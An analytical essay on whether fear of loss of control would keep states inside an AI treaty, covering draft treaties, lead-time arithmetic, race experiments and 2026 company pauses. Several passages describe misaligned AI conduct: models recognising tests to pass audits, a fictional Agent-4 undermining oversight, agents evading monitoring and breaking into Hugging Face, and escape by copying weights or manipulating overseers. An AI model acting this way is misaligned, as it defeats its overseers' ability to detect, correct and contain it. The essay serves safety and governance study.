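# Whether the danger of a rushed AI sprint deters states from leaving an AI treaty

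## What would leaving an AI treaty to sprint involve, and why might the danger deter it?

An AI treaty is an agreement between states that limits how far or how fast its members may develop advanced AI. No government had publicly joined one by October 2026, but researchers have drafted several. These drafts are mainly meant to prevent or delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. One worry is that a member could openly withdraw and then sprint, meaning build much more capable AI as fast as it can.

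A state that sprints is seeking a decisive advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on all other states. Whether it could gain one depends on its lead and its breakout time. Its lead is how much sooner it would reach a given capability than its nearest rival. Its breakout time is how long it would take, from the start of the sprint, to reach the capability that the treaty exists to prevent. If a state has a breakout time of ten months and a lead of four months, its rivals have ten months to stop it. If they fail, it alone holds the new capability for four months.

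Some people think the danger of the sprint would itself keep states in the treaty. Safety work is the research, testing, monitoring and containment that developers do to prevent misalignment and loss of control. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and control is lost when people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the system. A state in a hurry might skip much of the safety work and end up with a system that attacks its makers along with everyone else. A leader who foresaw this might prefer to stay in the treaty.

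### Two treaties a state might leave

What leaving involves depends on what the treaty restricts. One complete draft treaty appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a threat to human survival. The paper proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades.

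The draft limits the computation used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs. It bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allows training below 10²² without approval. The ceiling is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about four times as much computation. Limits on computation alone would not restrain capabilities for long, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability roughly threefold each year. So the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable.

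To check compliance, the coalition would track down AI chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility that inspectors could physically access. The coalition would monitor the research ban through intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

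All of this is meant to catch secret cheating, where a state does banned work while still a member. A state that leaves the treaty does so openly, and Scher and colleagues concede that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones. The coalition would rely on enforcement and on denying chips to outsiders to deal with overt violations.

Under Article XV of the draft, as summarised by MIRI's team, a state that withdraws must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters and its other means of building superintelligence. Even after leaving, it remains subject to "Protective Actions" if it races. These escalate from sanctions to cyber operations to seizing or disabling hardware. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, has a similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with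 Annotations*. Under it, the parties presume that any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, so they would not have to prove an offender's intent.

A state that obeyed Article XV would have very little left to sprint with by the end of its 12-month withdrawal period. A fast sprint would break the withdrawal terms as well as the spirit of the treaty, and the other members would have grounds to act as soon as the state refused to give up its chips. But the chips are on its own territory, and it may refuse anyway. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that breakout time could be short because their agreement lets existing chips keep running, whereas a state might need a decade or more to rebuild if the members had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them.

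The US-China deal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), usually called Plan A, would permit far more. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends the plan but does not claim that governments will follow it. In its scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They prohibit an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up the next, but allow progress short of that. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the plan's text, describes a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same rate, with a pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.

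Washington and Beijing would jointly control the supply of new chips and locate 98.5% of the old ones, by the project's estimate. The chips would then go to data centres that the other side may audit. The project calculates that a government that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. Developers would also have to publish what they do in their research data centres. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo explained that if auditors came only once a month, a developer could "go crazy" until the next visit. Continuous openness is meant to shorten the detection lag, which is the time between the start of a sprint and its discovery by rivals.

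Plan A relies more on hardware than on legal terms to deal with a breakdown of the agreement. Under what Kokotajlo calls mutually assured compute destruction, each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began. The chips might stop working unless the rival kept sending them a code. The United States might also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China might build its new ones in Canada, so that each could seize the other's data centres without attacking the other's homeland. The aim is to put both sides back where they started, because the computing power built up under the deal would otherwise make a later race much faster.

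The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan has almost no procedure for settling disputes between the two governments short of this destruction. One of the plan's authors replied that even the "relatively structureless" version, in which nations "muddle through" case by case, would improve on the present. If the critique is right, a state that wanted to leave Plan A would have no formal process for doing so. It would stop cooperating, and its rival would have to decide whether to wreck a large part of both economies.

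### Punishment and self-deterrence

Deterrence usually means that a state holds back because a rival threatens to punish it, here with sanctions, sabotage or the loss of data centres. Self-deterrence means that a state holds back because it fears what its own action would cause. If every other member of the treaty lost the means to respond to an exit, a state that had stayed only because of the threat of punishment would leave, while one whose leaders feared their own sprint would stay.

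Self-deterrence needs no inspectors, so a long detection lag does not weaken it, and it should discourage secret cheating as much as open exit. But it depends entirely on what decision-makers believe, which other states cannot inspect. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A imagined that each government could run superintelligence without the other's knowledge. The deal would then survive only if each was convinced enough of the danger to refuse on its own account. The commenter thought such conviction was possible, but "a significantly higher bar" than a verified deal requires.

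In practice, both kinds of deterrence depend on governments believing that a sprint is dangerous. Starting the mutual destruction of data centres would be ruinous for a government, so it will do so only if it thinks the alternative is worse. Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, argues in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) that the arrangement is stable only while both governments remain strongly convinced that a fast intelligence explosion carries an unacceptable risk of AI takeover. That conviction could fade as presidents and public support change, leaving a would-be sprinter with less to fear from both its own sprint and its rival.

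Loss of control also endangers every state, whichever one causes it. This gives the other treaty members a strong reason to stop a sprint. But a government that restrains itself is still not safe, because another state's sprint could kill its people just as surely.

### The argument in five premises

Written out, the case that the danger deters exit looks like this:

1. Exit pays only if the state's lead yields a decisive advantage in time.
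2. A short lead forces the state to skip safety work.
3. Skipped safety work makes loss of control likely.
4. For the exiting state, that outcome is worse than staying in the treaty.
5. The state's leaders believe all of this when they decide.

If all five hold, the leaders stay. Each of them raises a question that the argument cannot settle by itself.

A state might leave the treaty to avoid losing to a rival, as well as to gain a decisive advantage. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. Forethought makes a similar point about Plan A: a government that fears a rival's secret project is tempted to go first to avoid being crushed. Such a government may go ahead even if it doubts that its lead is long enough to win.

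Whether a short lead would squeeze out safety work depends on how much of that work is needed. Scher and colleagues think the United States might be able to pause alone for around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, which is a rough measure of the American lead in late 2025. Kokotajlo thinks it will probably take more than a year to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He suspects that human researchers working without AI help would need more than a decade. On those figures, the lead is far too short to solve alignment. But a government would see no conflict between speed and safety if it thought six months was ample or if it had a lead of several years. A state with a very long lead has the best prospect of dominance and the least need to hurry, so the danger may be the weakest deterrent for the states most tempted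 to leave.

Opinions range widely on how likely loss of control is if a state skips the work. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance that AI advances cause human extinction at around 10%. Kokotajlo considers loss of control more likely than not under race conditions, and Yudkowsky and Soares regard everyone's death as the straightforward result of building superintelligence with anything like present knowledge. None of these views is specific to a state that leaves a treaty and sprints.

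The danger threshold, as used here, is the probability of loss of control above which leaving the treaty to sprint is worse for a state than staying. Staying is also risky. Kokotajlo himself gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the world adopts Plan A. A leader would therefore be comparing two gambles, and the threshold would depend on how much he or she valued winning.

The danger can deter leaders only if they believe in it. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. Even a state that later signs a treaty may not have accepted the danger, because governments can join for other reasons. Astral Codex Ten explains China's agreement to Plan A partly by the fact that China is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. A state that signed because it was losing no longer has that reason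 to stay once it thinks it can win, and even a state that signed out of sincere concern may have different leaders by the time it decides whether to leave.

### The claim that no informed state would want to leave

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the boldest version of the argument. On the same website, the page *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* opens with the answer "Not if they understand the threat." They argue that a country would have no incentive to rush ahead if it understood the danger and how far everyone is from making a superintelligence follow its operators' intent. It would want to join the treaty and help enforce it, out of fear for its own survival. On this view, a state would gain nothing by sprinting, because no realistic lead would leave time for the safety work needed.

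Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, reaches the same conclusion from national interest. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that superintelligence could defeat any government's security forces and wipe out humanity, so a state gains nothing if anyone, "including itself", builds it. On this view, a state should fear its own superintelligence as much as a rival's, and that fear should deter it from building one.

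These claims are about what states would want if they understood the danger correctly, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that much depends on this condition. They grant that some state might be reckless enough to try if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think those odds are badly wrong, but a leader who believes them will not be deterred. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate an agreement. Even if it is, the fear that led an ambitious government to sign could easily be too weak to keep it in the treaty once it had a lead.

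Yudkowsky and Soares cite North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but, they argue, has never used them against its enemies because it understands that a nuclear war has no winners. The example supports the modest point that governments avoid knowingly destroying themselves. It is weaker evidence that danger would keep a state in an AI treaty, since North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built the bomb. It could do so because a state can own a nuclear weapon without firing it, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares believe that building superintelligence would itself be fatal. The dispute is over whether a government would see building a very capable AI as self-destruction.

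People who make the strong claim that the danger deters a sprint do not rely on it when they design treaties. Yudkowsky and Soares call for monitoring and, if a state presses ahead, military force. Miotti wants export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. MIRI's team plans for a state that believes it can reach superintelligence before anyone stops it and takes the risk. The team warns that other members might then abandon the agreement and join the race. Astral Codex Ten names the collapse of the deal as the biggest risk of going too slowly under Plan A, and cites the short life of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran.

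A self-enforcing treaty is one that every member keeps because leaving would make it worse off, even without outside punishment. The danger would make an AI treaty nearly self-enforcing only if all five premises held for every member able to sprint, for as long as the treaty lasted. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true of a particular government, and the five were independent, the whole argument would have about a 33% chance of holding for that government. But the premises are surely not independent. A government that expects loss of control is also more likely to think that leaving is a bad bargain, so the true figure could well be higher.

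## Would a state with a short lead skip safety work?

A state that sprints has a limited number of months before its nearest rival catches up, and safety work competes for them with everything else it wants to do. Call the lead L. Let S be the months by which safety work delays the use of the new system, and let U be the months the state then needs to turn that system into an advantage its rivals cannot undo. The state is still ahead at the end only if

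S + U < L.

Suppose U, the time the sprint takes without safety work, is three months, and a sensible safety programme takes four. The state then needs a lead of more than seven months to finish both before its rival catches up. If its lead is six months, it has less than three for safety and must drop over a quarter of the programme. If its lead is three months, it has no time for safety, and even if it skipped all safety work, it would finish just as its rival caught up.

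| Lead | Time left for safety when U is 3 months | Does a 4-month programme fit? | Does a 12-month programme fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | none | no | no |
| 6 months | under 3 months | no | no |
| 9 months | under 6 months | yes | no |
| 12 months | under 9 months | yes | no |
| 18 months | under 15 months | yes | yes |

The four-month programme is only an illustration. If Kokotajlo is right that alignment will probably take more than a year to solve, the lead would have to exceed 15 months. Real leads look shorter. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, roughly estimated that American AI companies are usually a few months apart at most and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A treaty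 could narrow the gap further by holding every member under the same ceiling, though a state that prepared in secret might start its sprint with a larger lead.

### What would loosen or tighten the budget

The arithmetic assumes that the rival does no safety work. If the rival also stops for R months of safety work, the condition loosens to S + U < L + R. If both sides run the same four-month programme, the safety work cancels out and a six-month lead is ample. But the leading state has to set its schedule before it knows R, and a planner who fears losing will assume R is zero.

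It also assumes that the rival steals nothing. A finished AI model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and a rival with enough chips could copy the file and catch up almost at once. If that happens two months after the model is finished, the state has had only two months of advantage, however far ahead it was. Each month of safety testing therefore gives the rival another month in which it might steal the weights. Better security would help, but it takes time too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights, though a state project would have that help.

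Finally, S counts only the safety work that delays everything else. If the state can do half of a four-month programme while it is still training the system, the delay falls to two months and the whole plan fits inside a six-month lead. But some tests cannot begin until the system exists, and parallel work needs people and chips that the sprint also needs. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that when Anthropic wanted more safety work done in late 2026, it moved over 100 technical employees away from the teams that make its models more capable.

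A state with a short lead could still do the safety work and accept that its rival will catch up, or settle for a smaller advantage that takes less time to secure. It could also decide that the sprint is hopeless and stay in the treaty. It has to skip safety work only if it insists on winning. Winning is presumably why a state would leave the treaty, but a government that left because it feared losing might be content with a tie.

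### What a hurried project would cut

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts about how the US government might safely run a single national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. A rushed project could skip the measures she recommends, though she did not write about states leaving a treaty.

A sprinting state would probably be most tempted to cut testing before internal use, meaning the checks on a new model before the project lets it write code, run experiments and help build its successor. These checks take time, while dropping the checks that precede a public release would gain the state little, because it may never release its system. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical teams to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever training has scaled up by a set amount, and whenever a model shows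 a capability on a list of dangerous ones. At formal checkpoints, the team would have to make a positive case that it is safe to continue. She wants to test this early because a powerful model could escape before its training is complete, by copying its weights to outside hardware or by manipulating the people who oversee it.

The delays from such checks accumulate because a sprint would pass through several generations of model. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to develop the next one, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Over three generations, the 14-day rule would add six weeks, while Amodei's recommended wait would add six to nine months, which would use up a typical lead.

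Containment and monitoring also take time, because AI agents work faster with an open internet connection and without someone reading their logs. They are hard to get right even without a deadline. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI risks, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. A state sprinting in secret would be unlikely to invite outside reviewers, so it might never learn of such a flaw.

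Alignment research has no natural deadline and rarely produces a result that a leader can use next month. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence, then disbanded the team in 2024. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a press report that the company never kept the promise. OpenAI was under commercial pressure at the time, but far less than the pressure on a government that had just broken with every other major power.

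Some safeguards take almost no time. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a channel for urgent intelligence that the United States set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An AI project could copy it cheaply. A leader bent on winning might still neglect it, because it would mainly be used to report reasons to stop.

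### Races in the laboratory

Nobody has observed a state sprinting towards superintelligence. The closest controlled evidence on how people trade safety for speed comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026), which recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

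Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out all of that player's earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90%. Under the 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing those earnings.

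The payoffs reward a player for being slightly less careful than the opponent. In a nine-round race under the 90% maximum, each player can expect 59 units if both always choose Safe and about 7 if both always choose Unsafe. But a player who chooses Unsafe once, against someone who never does, takes the whole prize at a 10% risk and can expect about 99.

Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time under the 10% maximum and about 56% of the time under the 60% and 90% maximums. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they did not. Participants' general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played. The 10% group differed from each of the other groups by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. But the researchers added that group later, and it contained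 a much larger share of South Africans. Once they controlled for nationality, age, sex and risk attitude, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Unsafe play fell by less than eight percentage points when the maximum risk rose ninefold, which suggests that danger alone may not make racers careful.

The opponent's choices seem to have mattered more. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The paper's title stresses falling behind, but the evidence for that is weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of playing Unsafe. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left the player's first move out of the model. When the player had just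 chosen Unsafe, the estimated association was in the opposite direction. The researchers had not planned any of these analyses in advance, and they warn against interpreting the associations as causal.

Every condition of the game included a rival, so it cannot show that competition made people reckless. The players also had no treaty to stay in, so the game is at best evidence of what a state would do once it was already racing.

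The penalty is the largest difference. In the game, a player who lost the race was safe and one player's setback did no harm to the other, whereas loss of control would endanger both sides. That could make a government more careful, because far more is at stake than a bonus of a few pounds, or less careful, because holding back gives no protection if the rival's system escapes. We can't tell from the experiment which effect would be stronger. I expect its finding about copying to carry over best, because a state that sees its rival cutting corners has the same reason to respond as a player does, but with much more at stake.

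Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game in August 2026 with AI language models as players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Among seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Most models used a narrow range of strategies, while people's strategies varied widely.

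The models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the player. When the instructions used the boldest description of the company's executive instead of the most cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well such models understand the game. The researchers tested this in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models and prompts they tested. I think the study provides almost no evidence about states, but it is a good reason to distrust predictions of a rival government's behaviour that come from asking a chatbot to play that government.

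### What AI companies did in 2026

Companies are closer to the real case, and their behaviour in 2026 gave mixed evidence. In February, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This policy matches the time budget almost exactly, because whether the company can stop depends on how long its lead is.

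In its filing for a stock market listing in October, Anthropic also warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

Yet the same filing disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. This was one of several stoppages that year. In the summer, after AI agents took unauthorised actions on the internet, OpenAI temporarily halted some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Anthropic did the same (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) noted that Anthropic had earlier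 said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed.

In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them got limited access to the internet. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. It also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

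The most telling case came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next frontier model in January instead of November. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. A six-week delay uses up a quarter of a six-month lead, so Anthropic apparently chose to give up a substantial part of whatever lead it had in a close race. Its shares rose by 15.9% that day, so investors do not seem to have been alarmed, although a single day's price can move for many reasons.

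These pauses show that competitors in a race will sometimes take precautions, but not that they will take enough. Most came after something had already gone wrong, and those of known length lasted only weeks. ABC News also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. A six-week delay offsets only part of that gain.

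The pauses may also have set each company back less than it seems, because the two rivals were slowing down at around the same time, so R in the time budget was above zero. A state that had just left a treaty could not count on its rivals slowing down. The other members might do no safety work, and they would have reason to sabotage its data centres before it finished. A government may also believe that coming second means defeat, whereas a company that comes second can still sell its product. Even Amodei, who wants the whole industry to slow down, rejects a complete halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

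A government has some advantages over a company in doing safety work. It has no shareholders, and it could merge rival laboratories and move the spare researchers to safety. It could also order a pause without worrying about losing customers. So the record of companies doesn't settle how a state would behave, but based on that record, I think a state is more likely to run a real safety programme that is too short than to neglect safety entirely.

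### Could a state be both fast and careful?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI involves being willing to sacrifice some safety for competitive advantage. This follows easily from their definition, on which an actor races if the goal of reaching AGI sooner mainly drives its decisions. It is harder to say how much speed a state would gain by skipping safety work.

A state that skips safety work might gain less than it expects, because some of that work makes AI more useful. Militaries need systems that follow orders, and a project wastes chips when its agents attack outside computers instead of doing their assigned work. Anthropic used its late-2026 delay partly to find and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, which any state worried about theft would want to do anyway. A competent sprint would include this kind of work, so it hardly belongs in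 S.

But usefulness is a poor guide to the failures that matter most here. A misaligned system might do excellent work for months because it had learned that good work keeps it running, and turn on its operators only when it could win. Fixing the faults that slow a project down would not necessarily reveal this misalignment. A state in a sprint is therefore most likely to skip safety work with no immediate payoff, such as checking whether a model that behaves well is doing so for the right reasons.

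A sprint might also speed up safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this argument, though they oppose racing. Researchers learn more about powerful systems when they have powerful systems to study, and capable AI could do much of the research. If AI cut a 12-month safety programme to three months, the programme would fit inside a lead of just over six months. But the project would be relying on a system to check itself or its successors before anyone had established that the system was trustworthy. AI would speed up capability research too, and a hurried leader would have to decide how to divide its help between capability and safety.

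Finally, a state with a longer lead might use some of it for safety work. With a lead of 12 months and a U of three, it could run the four-month programme twice and still finish ahead. Anthropic's delay suggests that some decision-makers would do something like this. But a government would have to know how long its lead was, and its rivals have good reason to hide their progress. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a national project have a special division to track foreign AI programmes, but even good intelligence would leave a wide range of estimates. If a government thought its lead was between four and 12 months, and feared defeat more than an accident, it would probably plan for four. That would leave it less than a month for safety work, even if its real lead was a year.

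## How likely is a rushed sprint to end in loss of control?

A state that left itself only a few weeks for safety work might still avoid losing control by luck. Its new system might happen to pursue the aims its makers intended, or one of the few remaining tests might expose a fault in time. Loss of control would require AI systems to do more and more of the research and their capabilities to rise faster than people can devise tests for them. A misaligned system would then have to pass whatever tests remain and gain so much access and influence that people could no longer stop it.

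Nobody has observed the whole sequence from a rushed sprint to loss of control, so we can't estimate its likelihood from past cases. There is some evidence about the separate steps.

### From haste to loss of control

A sprinting state would hand research over to AI because that is the quickest way to extend a lead. Forecasters express the resulting speed-up as a multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a project makes as much progress on algorithms in four weeks as it would in six without AI. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the leading company has this speed-up in early 2026.

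People can keep up with a small speedup in AI research. Suppose thorough tests of a new model take two months to design and run. If research moves at 1.5 times its normal pace, the project makes three months' worth of normal progress in that time, and the results still describe something close to the system in use. At 10 times the normal pace, it makes 20 months' worth, and the results describe a system far behind the one in use. The project's leaders can then halt research until the tests are finished, which uses up their lead, or carry on without the results.

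Even up-to-date tests may miss misalignment. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that training rewards a model for what it does, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour. *AI 2027* gives the example of a model that has learned to be honest. It might be committed to honesty, or honest only because honesty earns good ratings, or honest only about things its evaluators can check. All three versions would pass the same test. To tell them apart, researchers would need to read the model's aims from its internal workings, but in the scenario their methods are not good enough.

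Leading models can also frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behavior, according to evidence Rendall and colleagues cite, including OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-6 Astra. A misaligned system waiting for its chance could use the same ability to pass the tests.

A project with more time has more chances to discover that its model is misaligned. Suppose a model is secretly misaligned and each audit has an even chance of revealing it. A single audit would miss the problem half the time, while four audits would all miss it only about 6% of the time. But this assumes that the audits fail independently. A model that recognises one audit as a test will probably recognise the next, so four similar audits may be little better than one. Researchers therefore also need time to invent different kinds of test.

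A misaligned model could do little harm without access to anything important, but in a sprint the model helps to build its successor, so the project itself gives it the access it needs. Rendall and colleagues write that a superintelligent system might then spread copies of itself across the internet, persuade people to keep it running, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. They also cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it might send its source code to weak but ambitious foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. In that case, a state that had left a treaty to get ahead of its rivals could find its own system helping those rivals.

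An AI system could harm people without hating them. It might take resources that people need, much as the builders of a dam may flood an anthill.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* puts these steps into a fictional story. The forecasters who wrote it published it in April 2025 and admit that much of it is guesswork. They started from the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and threw away many drafts before reaching one they found plausible. That draft became the race ending. They then wrote a more hopeful ending from roughly the same premises.

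The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research because it wants to beat both its American rivals and China. For the same reason, it mostly blocks its security staff, who are about 5% of its employees, from adopting policies that could slow research. By mid-2026, the leading Chinese company is about six months behind, and the Chinese government has begun to pool the country's AI researchers.

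In the scenario *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gradually becomes a workforce of AI systems under a shrinking group of human managers, who understand less and less of what the systems do. Each new model is more capable and harder to supervise than the last. The fourth main generation, Agent-4, is misaligned but seems to follow its instructions. It quietly undermines the managers' oversight and prepares to shape the aims of its successor, Agent-5. In the race ending, OpenBrain's leaders keep using Agent-4 despite evidence that it is misaligned, because China is close behind. Agent-4's successors eventually wipe out humanity.

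The leaders in this story repeatedly decide to continue, without ever choosing catastrophe. Each decision looks defensible to someone who fears losing, and the warning they receive is too ambiguous to settle whether they should stop. A government in a sprint could easily reason the same way.

The story is much weaker as evidence of how likely this is. Each added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true exactly as written, even as it makes the scenario easier to imagine. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls the story's predictions remarkably accurate so far, which is a reason to take its authors' judgement about the pace of AI seriously. But a forecaster could be right about how quickly AI agents improve at programming and wrong about whether they will turn on their makers, and nothing had yet tested the prediction about Agent-4.

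OpenBrain also races with its government's support, and no treaty has restrained it. A state that had just left a treaty might rush even more, but it might have safety research that OpenBrain lacks.

### How the odds change with time

Most published estimates of AI risk include no stated assumption about how much time the developers have. In a July 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), however, Kokotajlo gave his view of several situations in which developers have different amounts of time for safety.

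| Situation | Kokotajlo's judgement |
|---|---|
| Development at the greatest possible speed | An aligned superintelligence is probably impossible |
| Conditions in mid-2026 | AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people |
| A delay of a few months | Probably not enough to solve alignment |
| About a decade under Plan A | Roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe |

One reason is that he expects developers to reach superintelligence through several changes of method, each with many training runs. They may have to stop several times to reassess, and perhaps start again with a different design. Another reason is that alignment may unavoidably require extra resources, much as a safe car requires seat belts. If it requires extra computation, training takes longer.

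These judgements put the risk of loss of control above 50% for a sprint that is at least as hurried as the race of mid-2026 and starts with no better understanding of alignment. They do not show how quickly the risk falls with more time. If most of the benefit came in the first three months, a state with a six-month lead could greatly reduce the risk and still keep half its lead. If the benefit came only after several years, spending those three months on safety would leave the sprint nearly as dangerous as a reckless one. Kokotajlo's answers suggest the second pattern, but he did not estimate the risk month by month.

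Time also helps only if leaders are willing to use it. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes Plan C, in which a responsible company is ahead and its leaders accept major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, to reduce the risk of AI takeover. A government that left a treaty to win the race might have the same lead but refuse to give up any of it. Plan A goes further and allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. A state could not do that and stay in the race.

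Other experts are less pessimistic than Kokotajlo, or at least less certain. Rendall and colleagues report a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, in which 40% of researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The question covered systems well short of superintelligence, and a system could seek power without getting it, so the answers do not measure the probability of loss of control. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found that it did not justify great confidence either that misaligned, power-seeking AI is a serious threat to human survival or that it is no threat at all.

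All of these figures are judgements. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no data on how often rushed or slower projects lose control of one. Kokotajlo's 15% reflects how worried he is after years of thinking about the problem, so it deserves some weight, but a leader who assigned 5% or 40% to the same situation would not be contradicting any measurement.

### The attack on Hugging Face

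The best recent evidence about control comes from systems far weaker than superintelligence. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. In August, METR published an investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, and OpenAI published its own technical report.

Rendall and colleagues cite both reports, and a third by the UK's AI Security Institute on another incident, as evidence that AI systems pursuing reward knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them. This fits the general worry that, because developers train systems with rewards that stand in for what they want, a capable system may earn the reward in a way they never intended.

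So the incident is good evidence that present systems will sometimes break their developers' rules, but much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would try to take over. OpenAI had given these agents hacking tasks, and breaking rules to earn a reward is very different from planning to seize power. People could also still investigate the agents afterwards and publish their findings.

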